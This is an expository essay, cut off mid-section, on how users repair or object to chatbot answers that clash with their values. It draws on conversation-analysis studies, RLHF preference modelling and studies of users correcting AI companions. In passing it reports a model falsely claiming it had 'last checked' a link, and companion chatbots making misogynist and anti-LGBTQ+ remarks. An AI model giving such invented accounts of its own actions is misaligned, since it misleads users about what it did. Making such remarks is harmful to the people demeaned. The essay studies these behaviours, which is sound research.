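# How users respond when an AI's answer clashes with their values, and what training keeps of it

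## Repair, sense-making and preference training: the basic ideas

A value clash is an exchange in which a user treats a chatbot's answer as conflicting with something important to them, whether or not others would see a conflict. The user may object, restate the request, rewrite the answer by hand, change the chatbot's settings or give up on it. Two fields of research are relevant to what happens next. Conversation analysis, a branch of sociology that studies recorded talk turn by turn, describes how people deal with trouble in conversation. Machine learning research describes how developers use people's judgements of answers to change a model. The two fields developed separately and use the word "preference" in different senses.

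In an invented exchange of four turns, a user writes that their mother is getting old and can no longer manage alone, and asks how to care for her. The model (the large language model behind the chatbot, which writes by predicting text piece by piece) advises the user to put their career first and choose a good care home. The user replies that in their family parents live with the children, and asks for a plan for that. The model then writes one, with a ground-floor bedroom, tasks divided among the siblings and a visiting nurse.

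The model's first answer may contain no factual errors. The care home may be excellent, and the career advice may suit many people. The user objects to an assumption about what a grown child owes a parent, and looking up facts can't settle that. If the model had named a care home that closed years ago, the user could have pointed to a fact. Findings about how people react to a chatbot's factual errors may therefore not carry over to value clashes, so the two kinds of evidence are best kept separate.

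### Repair

Conversation analysts use "repair" for the practices by which speakers stop to deal with a problem of speaking, hearing or understanding. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) is the standard account, based on a large collection of taped everyday talk. It uses "repair" rather than "correction" because many of the repairs on the tapes involved no mistake. One speaker searches for the name of a girl she went to school with and finally gets to "Karen", without replacing anything she had said. Other speakers break off and redo a phrase that sounded fine. Mistakes can also go unrepaired, as when an Avon saleswoman calls a perfume "the newest fragrances" and her customer just says "uh huh".

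A trouble source is the word, claim or action that a repair is aimed at. Because people often repair things that aren't errors and leave errors unrepaired, Schegloff and his co-authors concluded that anything can in principle become a trouble source. The answer in the mother's case could therefore be one even if it contained no error, because something becomes a trouble source when somebody treats it as one.

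They also distinguished who starts a repair from who completes it, a difference that people usually overlook when they talk about "correcting someone". All four combinations appear in the transcripts.

| Who starts the repair | Who completes it | Example from the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker of the trouble source | The same speaker | A speaker says "this year", then "I mean this quarter" |
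| The listener | The speaker of the trouble source | Dan says Al is here today; Roger asks "He is?"; Dan changes it to "Well he was" |
| The speaker of the trouble source | The listener | A speaker cannot recall the first name of a Mr Watts; the listener supplies "Dan" |
| The listener | The listener | One person says the group was "playing around"; the other puts in "fooling around" |

Attempts also fail. Roger asks Ken for his opinion, waits two seconds, gets only "Hm?" and tells him to forget it.

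Some of the four combinations are much more common than others. Speakers mostly correct themselves, which Schegloff and colleagues explain by the order in which chances to repair come up. The speaker gets the first chance, within the turn that contains the trouble, and another in the brief gap after it. The listener's turn comes next, and then the speaker gets one more chance. Nearly every repair starts within these three turns. Listeners rarely interrupt to start one, and they often wait briefly even after the speaker has finished, which gives the speaker a little more time to notice the trouble.

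When listeners do step in, they usually point out the problem and let the speaker fix it. They say "Huh?" or "Who?", repeat part of what they heard, or offer a guess beginning "You mean". People who try several of these in a row tend to move from vaguer ones to ones that locate the problem more precisely. In one exchange, Ken says somebody likes "that waiter over there", Al answers "Wait-er?", and Ken says "Waitress, sorry". Al plainly knew the right word but let Ken correct himself.

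Schegloff and his co-authors argue that listeners tend not to supply a correction themselves because a listener who understands well enough to correct also understands well enough to reply, and the reply is what should come next. A correction displaces that reply, so people tend to hear a correction from someone else as disagreement, and those who offer one often soften it into a guess or a joke. Schegloff and his co-authors noticed one apparent exception, parents talking to children, though they had looked at only a little recorded material of that sort. They support the general pattern with extracts and a skew that "even casual inspection" reveals, not with counts. The extracts make a good case for the mechanism but don't establish a rate.

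We can use the 1977 scheme to work out how typing to a chatbot changes repair. Users who have second thoughts delete the words before sending, so their earliest self-repairs do not appear in the interaction log, the stored record of the messages. An ordinary chatbot writes only when a message arrives, so a user's meaningful pause does not prompt it to revise its answer. In the exchange about the mother, the trouble can therefore first show in the third turn.

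What the user does there fits the scheme in two ways, depending on what counts as the trouble source. If it is the model's advice, the user has started a repair by pointing to what is wrong and left the model to complete it, much as Al left "waitress" to Ken. If it is the user's own opening message, which never mentioned that parents in this family live with their children, the user is repairing their own earlier words after seeing from the answer how the model interpreted them.

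### "No, I meant" and "that is wrong"

Third-position repair is when a speaker fixes their own earlier words after a reply shows they were misunderstood. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, starts from the observation that every reply shows how the person replying understood what came before. Someone who answers "Fine" to "How are you?" shows, without meaning to, that they heard a question, thought it was finished, and believed it called for a short answer. If they misunderstood, the first speaker can see that from the reply and say so.

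One of his cases comes from a civil defence headquarters. The press officer asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. The engineer thinks she is asking about shelters and starts pointing them out. She says she doesn't mean the shelters, she means the roads. The engineer says "Oh!" and, after eight seconds, starts answering about the roads.

Schegloff found that such turns draw on up to four components, nearly always in the same order:

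1. An opening that starts the repair, usually "no".
2. An acceptance, such as "that's okay", which appears almost only when the other person took the original words as a complaint and has apologised or made an excuse.
3. A rejection of the misunderstanding: "I don't mean the shelters".
4. The repair proper, usually beginning "I mean".

Any of the four components may be missing. In the repair proper, speakers may repeat their point more clearly, contrast it with what the other person heard, rephrase it, give specific examples or explain themselves. The order matters to speakers, who will cut themselves off after beginning "I mean", put in a component that belongs earlier, and start "I mean" again. The repair proper comes last because it reopens the original turn for a fresh response, which in the example is the model's second plan.

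"Third position" is a place in a sequence, not necessarily the third turn. Schegloff explains in *Third turn repair* that the repair reacts to a response, which can come late. For example, a fire dispatcher asks a caller for the house number, and the caller, apparently hearing "phone number", says there is no phone. The dispatcher says "Sir?", the caller repeats the answer, and only then does the dispatcher say "No I mean the uh house number". A log search that checks only every third message would miss this repair.

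The speaker in these turns uses "no" to begin repairing their own earlier talk, though it can look like disagreement with the other person. Schegloff adds that people who are disagreeing do not usually open with a bare "no". If the user in the example had written, "No, I meant caring for her at home," they would be treating the model's advice as a reasonable answer to a question they did not intend, and the only fault would be a vague first message. If the user had instead written, "That is wrong, you don't send your mother away for the sake of a job," the question would not be in dispute, and the user would be objecting to the answer itself.

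The user in the example wrote neither sentence. A remark about how one's family lives can supply a missing fact, be a reproach, or do both, and an objection to values may not fit a definition built around speaking, hearing and understanding. The difference between a missing fact and a reproach matters in practice. If the first message was merely vague, the model needed more information. If the answer was objectionable, it expressed a view of family duty that this user rejects, and a better-worded question would only have hidden that view.

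Third-position repair also depends on the user being able to see the misunderstanding in the reply. Bensen (2026), in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, reports a coding session in which the user had postponed some work on a framework to a later date. The model opened with "Got it" and then listed doing that work later among the things to stop. A user can easily miss a reversal that follows an agreeable opening. The evidence is thin, since both of Bensen's cases come from Bensen's own chats and nobody else coded them. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the model understood just because the user never said "no, I meant".

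### Finding sense in an answer

Users also do a lot to keep trouble from surfacing. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who founded ethnomethodology, the study of the methods people use to make sense of everyday life, ran an experiment in the late 1950s that shows how far this can go. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) describes the set-up. Garfinkel told people they were helping to explore an alternative to psychotherapy. They used a microphone to ask yes-or-no questions about a serious personal problem to a "counsellor", whose answers were random. After each answer, the microphone went silent and they spoke their reflections aloud.

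Garfinkel (2019), in *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures (1959)*, prints some of the transcripts. In one, a physics student with poor grades asks about ten questions. The student is first told that they can get the degree, even with a hated course in nuclear physics still to pass, and that they can improve their study habits. A few questions later, the student is told that they cannot develop good enough habits, will not get a physics degree and should quit school. They are also told that they will get an Air Force commission but will never get a degree in anything. The student concludes that it would be foolish to go on with the degree and that they should leave and take the commission, "but how I don't know".

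Everyone in the experiment got through the ten questions without difficulty. People heard the answers as advice from someone who had their problem in mind. When an answer contradicted an earlier one, they decided that the adviser had learned more or changed his mind, or that they had put the question badly. They credited the adviser with thoughts that had come from their own questions. Another participant, who had asked about a relationship across religious lines, said afterwards, "I heard what I wanted to hear in most of the situations". Some suspected a trick, but the suspicion faded when the answers made good sense, and it was least likely to last when they matched what the person already thought. Garfinkel reports these findings with words like "typically" and "many", so the experiment shows that people can interpret answers this way but gives little idea of how much they vary in doing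 so.

People made sense of the advice by drawing on what they assumed they and the adviser both knew about how families, schools and jobs work. Their values mattered here because this shared picture had to be one they recognised as right and proper. If the adviser's answers fitted it, they judged the advice sound.

Applied to the exchange about the mother, this suggests that the user could have found a way to make sense of the model's first answer. Garfinkel did not test this inference. The user could have read "Put your career first" as a hint about keeping up the income that a shared household needs, but objected instead. Other users will have silently reinterpreted such answers and carried on, so a log without complaints may mean that the user was satisfied or had worked hard to make sense of the answer.

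Garfinkel thought this work rested on what he called trust conditions. In Eisenmann and colleagues' summary, each person assumes that the others are following the same rules and are assuming the same of them. Each treats the others as competent until they show otherwise. People can adapt the rules as they go, and let small oddities pass. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, draws out a further assumption, that the other party can account for what they did. An account is an explanation or excuse for conduct that somebody has treated as a problem, and people expect to get one if they ask.

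Garfinkel applied these ideas to ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, which Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the mid-1960s. ELIZA searched what the user typed for keywords and returned prepared phrases; the word "mother" could prompt a question about the user's family. Weizenbaum was startled that people felt it understood them, and called this delusional thinking. Garfinkel, who worked with the program in 1967 and 1968, thought they were making sense of its replies as they would anyone's, and that the program's success depended on that effort. He wrote scripts meant to make the conversation break down, because one can see what the effort consists of when it fails.

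Present-day models reply far more aptly than ELIZA did, but users still run into trouble when they assume a model can account for what it says. Erdal examined 24 conversations with ChatGPT in which users pursued a factual error over several turns. In one, a user who had received a string of useless web links for a laptop complained that a robot was supposed to make life easier. The model apologised and suggested that the link might have changed since it "last checked", though it had checked nothing. A user making the ordinary assumptions will take this as an explanation, but a model has no memory of why it produced an earlier answer. Erdal selected conversations of this kind, so they cannot show how common such complaints are, and all 24 concern facts. They do show that some users hold a chatbot to account much as they would a person.

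### From comparisons to a trained model

What a user says in the third turn affects the model's fourth turn because the earlier messages are part of the text the model continues. The user's message alone does not change the model for anyone else. Developers have to train the model on data to do that. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from a model that has already learned to predict text by training on a vast body of writing.

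1. Developers train the model on examples of instructions with good answers, so that it responds to a request and does not merely continue it.
2. People compare answers. A rater sees a prompt, such as the question about the ageing mother, with two answers, and picks the better one. A large collection of such choices is called preference data. Developers use it to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a score.
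3. The first model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the model that came out of step 1, since otherwise the training tends to find odd text that scores well and reads badly.

Step 2 needs a link between a score, which nobody observes, and a choice, which the rater actually makes. The common link is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If answer A has the score rA and answer B the score rB, the probability that a rater picks A is

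P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Suppose A is the plan for living together and B is the advice to choose a care home, and the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, exp(-1) is about 0.368, and 1/(1 + 0.368) is about 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that raters would prefer the plan for living together in about 73 of 100 comparisons between these answers. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

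The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so 12 and 11 would give the same 0.73. It has no term for why a rater chose an answer. A split of 73 to 27 might come from raters who all lean mildly the same way, or from two groups of families with firm and opposite convictions, one larger than the other. A reward model that is given only prompts and answers will fit both situations with the same pair of scores.

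"Preference" means different things in AI training and conversation analysis. In training, a preference is someone's ranking of one answer above another. In conversation analysis, it is a structural bias between kinds of reply, and Schegloff and colleagues say explicitly that they do not mean the speakers' motives. For example, even a guest who dreads a party will accept an invitation promptly but refuse it only after a pause and with an excuse. Acceptance is therefore the preferred reply, whatever the guest wants. Similarly, the preference for self-correction that Schegloff and colleagues describe does not mean that people enjoy correcting themselves. A chatbot answer that contradicts the user can therefore be dispreferred in conversation analysis and still be the answer that most raters prefer.

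Two questions follow from these literatures taken together. The first is whether the moves people make in a value clash appear in interaction logs in a form that researchers can recognise and distinguish from complaints about facts. Some will not, because a user who rewrites the care-home advice in a separate document, or closes the window and phones a sister, sends no further message. The second is whether training keeps the moves that do appear. In the third turn of the example, the user gave a reason and asked for something specific. A comparison between two answers to the opening question would include neither the reason nor the request unless someone added that turn to the record.

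## How people object to offensive remarks in human conversation

Recordings of people objecting to one another's remarks give a baseline for value clashes with chatbots. Conversation analysts have mostly studied such objections under the heading of "-isms", their shorthand for racism, sexism, heterosexism and the like. Whitehead and Stokoe (2015), in *Producing and Responding to -isms in Interaction*, point out that scholars show no sign of agreeing on where to look for racism. Many psychologists look in people's minds, while other scholars look at the unequal outcomes that institutions produce. Whitehead and Stokoe therefore ask whether anyone in the recording treats a remark as prejudiced, rather than starting from a definition. The definition of a value clash follows the same principle.

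The approach can show how people object to offensive remarks, but not how often they let such remarks pass. In an exchange in Robles (2015), *Extreme Case (Re)formulation as a Practice for Making Hearably-Racist Talk Repairable*, Greg tells Kelsey that a lottery winner is black, "so you know" she will waste the money, and Kelsey goes along with it. Nobody treats the remark as a problem, so there is no objection to study.

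### Echoing a remark in a more extreme form

In more than 50 hours of recordings from California, Colorado and New Hampshire, Robles found 26 instances, in 16 conversations, of people explicitly naming a racial category. Seven of these concern how listeners object. Robles was most interested in a practice where the listener jokingly takes the remark at face value and replies with a more extreme version of it. The speaker can then hear what was wrong with the remark and withdraw it, tone it down or explain it.

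In one recording, Christa says that Mexicans drink beer, not tea. Jill, laughing, says that all they drink is beer, in the morning. Robles adds "with the morning's newspaper", and Jill says they don't read. Christa says quietly, "I didn't say that". People normally use words like "all" and "everybody" to make a claim harder to dispute. Jill instead uses "all" to exaggerate Christa's claim until it sounds absurd.

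A longer example comes from a conversation among three students about where to live next year.

1. Selina says she wanted a single room, "but it smells funny cuz of the Chinese people". She swears under her breath, and Geoff laughs.
2. She begins "I mean", stops, and after a second of silence says "whatever". Nobody speaks for two seconds.
3. She insists that the place really does smell weird. After another two seconds of silence, she explains that the smell is "their food".
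4. Bill says "hm", waits a second, and asks in a southern accent whether anywhere else smells like fried chicken.
5. After two more seconds, Selina answers with a drawn-out "No?" Geoff, talking over her, asks whether it smells like black people, and both men laugh.
6. Selina tells them they are terrible. Geoff replies that she is the one who just made fun of Chinese people, and calls her a hypocrite.
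7. Selina denies it. She only said that their food, sometimes, when cooked, is a little stinky. A second later she shouts "SHUT UP", and there is laughter.

Selina notices the problem with her remark before anyone points it out, and by the third step she attributes the smell to the people's cooking rather than to the people themselves. But Bill then names a food that Americans link with a notorious stereotype of black people, and Geoff states the stereotype. The comparison suggests that her remark is still objectionable even if she meant only the food. Selina weakens her remark but never withdraws it. The men then drop the subject, so Robles can't tell whether they wanted an admission or were only teasing.

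Christa doesn't take her remark back either. Elsewhere in the collection, a speaker who had described some Indians as loud heard her friends joke about "quiet American tourists", and then made clear that she did not mean all Indians. The recordings are therefore better evidence that an echo gives speakers a chance to correct themselves than that they take it. They don't support the more confident claim, in a Loughborough University workplace guide that cites Robles among other research, that people "tend to get the message" and correct themselves after a sarcastic echo.

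The people Robles recorded also knew each other well and knew they were being recorded. Robles finds it hard to imagine anyone doing this in an institutional setting. She also concedes that the joking could be a way to avoid taking racism seriously.

### Giving the speaker a chance to back down

Strangers talking on the radio can't joke with each other the way friends can. Whitehead (2015), in *Everyday Antiracism in Action*, used more than 120 hours of call-in shows from three South African stations, with most of the shows broadcast in 2008. Race came up in over 620 stretches of talk. In 53 cases, somebody objected to what another person had said, clearly because of its racial content. These figures can't be used to calculate a rate of objection, because many of the 620 stretches may have contained nothing to object to.

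The gentlest objection Whitehead describes is silence. Earlier callers had accused a newspaper column of racism, partly for suggesting that colonialism had been good for Africa. A new caller says that Africa "isn't the only third world country that benefited from colonialism", and the host stays silent for a full second. The caller lists more countries, and the host is silent again. The caller says that white countries helped others develop, then adds that they also caused a lot of problems. After a third silence, he says that he is Chinese and so isn't defending the white people. The host finally says "Mm" and, soon after, thanks him for calling.

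The host never disagreed. Whitehead points out that each silence might only have been room for the caller to continue, and argues that this uncertainty is useful because the caller could soften his position without anyone having accused him of anything. But he did not give it up, and ended by repeating that "the fact is the fact".

Hedging can have a similar effect. Another caller, discussing violence against women, says that non-white South Africans like himself "have a different attitude towards females". The host pauses, says "well", restarts several times and then cites a study by a women's organisation that found such violence was as common in Sandton as in Soweto, two contrasting parts of Johannesburg. The host attributes the facts to a third party and also rules out wealth as an explanation, so the correction is not aimed directly at the caller. The caller soon says, "Okay I was stereotypical",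 criticising himself more harshly than the host had.

In a third call, the speaker refuses the chance. The caller complains that buses bring children from "the black townships" into crowded suburban schools.

1. The host pauses and says that people have to go to school. He says nothing about race, so the caller could drop it too.
2. The caller repeats the complaint with the race spelled out, saying that they are busing black children from black areas into formerly white ones.
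3. The host talks over her, says "I'm sorry", addresses her by name and begins to object to the phrase "black areas".
4. Before he can finish, she says, "Yes I'm a racist."
5. He says he won't talk to her any more, and the call is over while she is still protesting.

The objection starts as a pause, becomes an interruption, and finally ends the conversation. In a fourth call, a caller says that "the African community" raises its children with hate, and the host skips the early steps and interrupts at once to tell him that he can't generalise like that. Whitehead reports that a large majority of the objections left speakers room to back down and that they typically did, but gives no count. The evidence that objections escalate from hints to open objection comes mainly from the one call about buses.

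Even the host who breaks in at once says "with respect" and grants that the caller has a grievance. Whitehead explains this mixture through "cross-cutting preferences", where a single remark makes two opposite replies preferred, in the structural sense. If a friend says, "I'm a terrible cook", agreement is preferred because the remark is an opinion, but disagreement is preferred because it is also self-criticism. An objection to a racist remark is dispreferred because it is a disagreement and close to an accusation. It is also preferred because a listener who lets the remark pass may seem complicit, especially in front of an audience. Objections therefore tend to be prompt in some respects and apologetic in others.

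These speakers had a reason to back down that won't exist in every value clash. The caller who admitted to being "stereotypical" evidently accepted that stereotyping is wrong. But someone who advises a person to find a care home for their mother hasn't broken a rule that everyone accepts, and may defend the advice. So recordings of racist remarks are weak evidence of how people handle that kind of clash.

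### When the offence is itself in dispute

Most speakers leave themselves a way to deny that they meant anything offensive, so Stokoe (2015), in *Identifying and responding to possible '-isms' in institutional encounters*, calls such a remark a "possible -ism". Stokoe studied recordings of mediators, who are supposed to be impartial, talking with people who were in disputes or considering mediation. The mediators either deleted the possible -ism, for instance by rephrasing a complaint without it, or challenged it, for instance by admonishing the speaker. Both responses departed from strict impartiality. Few people in the recordings explicitly called a remark racist or sexist.

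Stokoe, Raymond and Whitehead (2024), in *Categories in Social Interaction*, print one of these encounters. Macy is in dispute with two neighbours, Gary and Henry, over her plants in a shared garden. She says that soon after she moved in, Gary accused her of being "like a Barbra Streisand". The name isn't openly insulting, so Macy has to explain the offence. She says it meant that she must be aggressive and Jewish, "which I am neither". She also says that Gary is antisemitic and that the quarrel was never really about plants. Both mediators then speak at once to question whether this is helpful, and steer the talk back to the garden. Nobody asks Gary what he meant or rules on whether the remark was antisemitic.

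Stokoe plays this recording in training workshops and stops it before the mediators reply. Most participants say they would explore the remark and ask Gary about it. This suggests that people find a direct response easier to recommend than to make. However, the participants are not the mediators in the recording, so the comparison can't show whether individuals do what they say they would. The Loughborough guide likewise notes that most people choose a direct challenge when asked hypothetically. A survey asking users what they would say to an offensive chatbot could therefore overstate how often they would object directly.

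Bystanders who object must also justify joining in. In *Challenging racism in public spaces*, Joyce and Sterphone (2022) analysed video of public disputes in which someone who overheard intervened against racism. The interveners timed and worded their remarks to oppose the racism without becoming a party to the dispute or having to explain why they had joined in. Joyce and Sterphone conclude that this takes careful coordination among everyone present. In a private chat with a model, there are no bystanders to intervene.

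### What these practices need from the other party

A hint works only if the other party notices it. The colonialism caller had to recognize a second of silence as doubt, and Selina had to recognize that a question about fried chicken was a comment on her remark. A chatbot cannot react to silence, and when a user types "hm" or a sarcastic echo, it has to work out from the words alone that the user is objecting.

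The speaker also has to be answerable for the remark. Geoff can hold Selina to what she said a minute earlier, and she has to deny, explain or soften it. Some users try to hold chatbots to account in the same way, as in Erdal's conversations, but a model cannot recall what it meant by an earlier answer.

People who back down usually have some standing to lose, such as a caller whom thousands of listeners could come to see as a racist. People who object gently are often protecting a relationship. A chatbot has no comparable standing among the user's friends or neighbours, and most users have no friendship with it to protect, though users of companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, may feel differently. Blunt objections should therefore be easier to make to a chatbot. But users also have less reason to object at all, because no audience will take their silence for agreement.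 Studies of human conversation can't settle which effect is stronger.

Some objections also depend on memory. In *Handling racism in a radio phone-in programme*, a presenter first treats an abusive call as rude and disruptive, then returns to it on air the next day and calls it xenophobia and racism. She could do so because she and her listeners remembered the call. Some chatbots keep notes between chats, but others don't, so a user who comes back a day later may have to repeat the offending answer before objecting to it.

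Typing also changes how people can object. It removes intonation, such as Bill's southern accent and the laughter in Jill's voice, and most of the meaning of a pause, since a two-minute gap may only mean that the user stepped away. Even so, Meredith and Stokoe (2014), in *Repair*, found that people carry out repair in one-to-one Facebook chat, including while composing a message, and they warn against assuming that typed and spoken interaction differ. Disputes over whether a remark was offensive also occur in typed conversation. Durrheim, Greener and Whitehead (2015), in *Race trouble*, analysed an online discussion at a South African university about whether it was defensible to call black student protesters "savages". Participants denied being racist and denied it on behalf of others. Cresswell, Whitehead and Durrheim (2014), in *The anatomy of 'race trouble' in online interactions*, likewise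 found that people repeatedly disagreed about what racism is.

### What to look for in chat logs

The human recordings suggest five expectations that researchers could test on interaction logs.

1. Users often skip the hinting stage. Their first reaction to an offensive answer should be an open objection more often than it is between people, because silence achieves nothing and there is less of a relationship to protect. The fair comparison is with typed chat between people. A comparison with speech would mix up the effect of typing with the effect of addressing a machine.
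2. Users soften their objections less. Phrases like "with respect" or "I see your point, but" should be rarer than on the radio, where even an irritated host used them.
3. Objections become more direct when the model repeats or defends its answer. Researchers would have to follow the same users from message to message. Users who give up send nothing further, so a simple average over later messages could show rising bluntness even if no individual became blunter.
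4. Some users object by echoing. Someone unhappy with the care-home advice might type, "Sure, ALL mothers love being packed off to a home." The sentence contains no word like "offensive" or "wrong", so a keyword search would miss it, and a program that took it literally would count it as agreement.
5. Some objections arrive late. A user may let an answer pass and return to it several messages afterwards, or in another chat, as the radio presenter did the next day. A search limited to the message right after the answer would record these users as content.

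## What users do when a chatbot's answer clashes with their values

Most of the direct evidence on value clashes comes from companion chatbots, many of which play fictional characters. Users who are attached to a companion may try harder to change an offensive answer than people who use an assistant for a practical task. Research on general assistants covers milder disagreements, and much of it measures how satisfied people were with an answer rather than how they responded to it.

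### How companion users explain an offensive remark

Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *User-Driven Value Alignment*, collected 77 complaints about discriminatory remarks by AI companions from seven social media platforms, including Reddit, TikTok and Xiaohongshu. They picked posts that described an incident clearly and drew a lot of discussion, so the collection isn't a random sample. They also interviewed 20 people who had posted such complaints and tried to correct a companion. All 20 had used companion apps for more than six months, at least five hours a week. Participants recalled the incident, then went back to the same companion and tried to change it while thinking aloud. Then they looked for a new companion that might say something discriminatory.

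Misogyny came up in 48 of the posts and prejudice against LGBTQ+ people in 30, with some overlap. Other users complained of remarks about weight, disability, race or poverty. In one post, a companion arguing with a disabled character threw the character's crutches out of the window. Participants knew they were talking to software, but one still said a discriminatory remark from an AI boyfriend felt like betrayal by a friend.

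Participants explained the remarks in three ways, and most gave more than one explanation. Seventeen described the companion as a machine that repeated its training data or reflected careless design. All 20 described it as an easily led baby that had picked up bad habits from other users. Eleven compared it to a cosplayer, someone who dresses up as a fictional character. On this view, a sneer at poor people was part of playing an emperor or a "domineering CEO".

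Users who see the chatbot as a machine blame its developers, those who see it as a baby blame other users, and those who see it as a cosplayer blame the script. Seeing it as a cosplayer can also remove the clash. One participant said they didn't mind some prejudice from a companion playing a playboy, because it suited the character. Another, whose companion was playing a figure from Chinese history and kept praising patriarchal values, wasn't sure whether to teach an ancient man about gender equality.

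### Seven ways of changing a companion

Fan and colleagues sorted what participants did into seven strategies.

| Strategy | What the user does | Participants (of 20) | Matching explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtrack, regenerate or rewrite | Deletes part of the chat, asks for a new answer or edits the companion's words | 11 (6 backtracked, 6 regenerated or rewrote, 1 did both) | Machine |
| Give low ratings | Clicks "dislike" or gives one star, often with reasons | 9 | Machine |
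| Reason and preach | Explains why the remark was wrong, like a teacher or parent | 11 | Baby |
| Gentle persuasion | Speaks kindly and appeals to feelings | 6 | Baby |
| Express anger | Shows hurt or fury and demands an apology | 7 | Baby |
| Change the character's settings | Edits the personality, backstory or sample dialogue | 8 | Cosplayer |
| Step out of the role-play, or hint | Adds a note marked "out of character", or narrates a change of heart | No total given | Cosplayer |

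Some of these moves have no counterpart in speech. A user who rewrites a reply can type an apology into it, and a user who hints can add a stage direction describing the companion's reaction. One participant told the companion that it shouldn't say such things, then wrote in brackets that it looked confused but was beginning to realise its mistake. This participant wrote both the hint and the reaction, whereas the host in Whitehead's radio recordings left a silence and waited for the caller to reconsider.

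Fan and colleagues suggest that users who see the chatbot as a machine use its controls, those who see it as a baby try to teach it, and those who see it as a cosplayer change its character settings. They caution that explanation and strategy don't always correspond, but the participant IDs they list match almost perfectly. The 17 people who described a machine are the same 17 who used the controls or gave low ratings, and all eight who changed a character's settings are among the 11 who described a cosplayer. People's beliefs may influence their choices, but the researchers coded both from the same interviews and may have inferred some of the beliefs from what people did. A better test would ask users to explain the remark before they respond to it.

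Participants found that the app's controls worked only briefly. One said that if you only backtrack, you have to do it again next time. Another thought that repeating this might one day tire them enough to give up the companion altogether. Backtracking also deletes shared history. A participant asked whether you would make your boyfriend forget several months together because of something he said in anger.

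Participants generally thought that patient explanation and gentleness had longer-lasting effects. One compared the process to raising a child, which takes time. Another said that a companion argues at first but gradually gives in, unlike some stubborn people. Anger was riskier. Two participants argued for hours without changing anything and ended up distressed, and a third won the argument but stayed indignant. Fan and colleagues discuss these three under anger but don't include them among the seven people counted as using it, so the counts are best read as approximate.

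When users stepped out of the role-play, the chatbot usually apologized quickly. One participant pointed out that the apology came from "the AI behind the character" and left the character as prejudiced as before. Another said that editing the settings to add respect for women made offensive remarks less likely, but a third found that old messages in the chat could still bring them back.

One participant's experience suggests that these users were changing their own conversations rather than the model. A companion became gentler as the participant kept talking gently to it, but the same companion made discriminatory remarks when the participant used a new account. That would be expected if the earlier messages had made it gentler, because a new account starts without them. Some users who gave low ratings wanted to change the companion for other people too. One hoped that good users' feedback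 would improve it for everybody, which depends on what the developer does with the ratings.

All of this evidence is self-reported and covers short-term effects. Fan and colleagues also chose participants who had kept using companion apps and tried to correct the chatbots, so the interviews can't show how many users left.

### What users choose when replies are suggested

In *How Do Users Negotiate Harmful Value Conflicts with AI Companions?* (2024, revised 2026), Xiao, Fan and colleagues followed users from message to message. They began with 146 complaint posts from January 2023 to August 2024. They left out quarrels that users had enjoyed as part of a story, and relied on each user's own description to decide whether a remark was harmful.

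They then sorted the posts by the value at stake, using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. Universalism, which covers tolerance and concern for all people, had the most posts (37), followed by Conformity (25), Power (23), Security (21), Hedonism (11), Self-Direction (9), Tradition (8), Achievement (5), Stimulation (4) and Benevolence (3). The sorting took judgement. A companion that told a user she was "not a real woman" went under Tradition and one that told a lesbian to try being bisexual went under Universalism, but another coder might have put both in the same group. The counts cover only public complaints, so they don't measure what offends users most often.

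Few of the posts resemble the exchange about the ageing mother. In the closest one, a companion chatbot playing a father calls his son stubborn for wanting to do what he loves instead of taking over the family business. Like the care-home advice, it concerns what parents and grown children owe each other, and many people would side with the father.

For the second part of the study, Xiao and colleagues built Minion, a browser extension that adds a help button to the companion sites Character.AI and Talkie. When a user pressed the button, a language model wrote four possible replies to the companion, each using a different strategy chosen at random from a set of eight. Users didn't see the names of the strategies and could always write their own reply instead.

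The researchers turned complaints from the first part into 40 companion chatbots, each with an offensive opening message, and 22 people spent a week trying to get them to respond differently. A task might be to get a boyfriend chatbot to accept a short skirt and apologise for its comments about it. Participants completed 274 tasks and used a suggested reply 919 times.

| Strategy | What the suggested reply does | Uses | Share |
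|---|---|---|---|
| Reason and preach | Gives moral reasons | 198 | 21.5% |
| Proposal | Suggests a concrete compromise | 177 | 19.3% |
| Interests | Looks for common ground | 136 | 14.8% |
| Gentle persuasion | Expresses hurt or care calmly | 118 | 12.8% |
| Rights | Appeals to a rule or an agreement | 114 | 12.4% |
| Express anger | Voices offence and demands better | 73 | 7.9% |
| Power | Threatens consequences | 62 | 6.7% |
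| Out of character | Interrupts the role-play | 41 | 4.5% |

Reasons, proposals and common ground make up more than half of the total, and anger and threats together about 15 per cent. Participants only picked replies that a language model had written, so these shares don't show how blunt people would have been in their own words, although they seem to count against the expectation that people soften their objections less with a chatbot. One heavy user began to copy the suggested phrasing and joked that it felt like two AIs having a conversation.

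All 22 participants tried a soft approach at some point, and Xiao and colleagues list 12 who also tried a hard one. Partway through a task, three participants became tougher when pleading failed, and three became gentler when toughness failed. One participant described threatening to divorce a companion chatbot husband, then turning affectionate once he backed down. Over the week, five participants grew less confrontational, while five others started softly and became tougher. These results don't support a simple rule that users escalate when a model holds its ground.

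Participants' responses also depended on the subject and the companion's character. They tended towards anger or threats when the companion insulted a minority or defended an oppressive tradition, but explained and bargained when it only objected to a hobby. They were harder on an "arrogant wealthy person" than on a mother or girlfriend, much as people go easier on those they are close to.

Some of the most inventive moves weren't on Minion's list. When a chatbot playing a princess ordered one participant to kneel, the participant claimed a rank that allowed them to report standing, and the princess agreed at once. Another participant, arguing with a rich heir who was cheating on his wife, invented evidence of his crimes. A third was talking to a parent who would not accept a gay child, and wrote "six months later" and "a year later" in brackets to give the parent time to change their mind.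 These users changed the situation to give the character a reason to give way, rather than refuting the offensive view. They could do this because the user and the chatbot make up the story as they go.

### Why 258 out of 274 is not a success rate

Participants settled 258 of the 274 tasks (94 per cent), but that rate does not measure how often users can talk a companion out of its prejudices.

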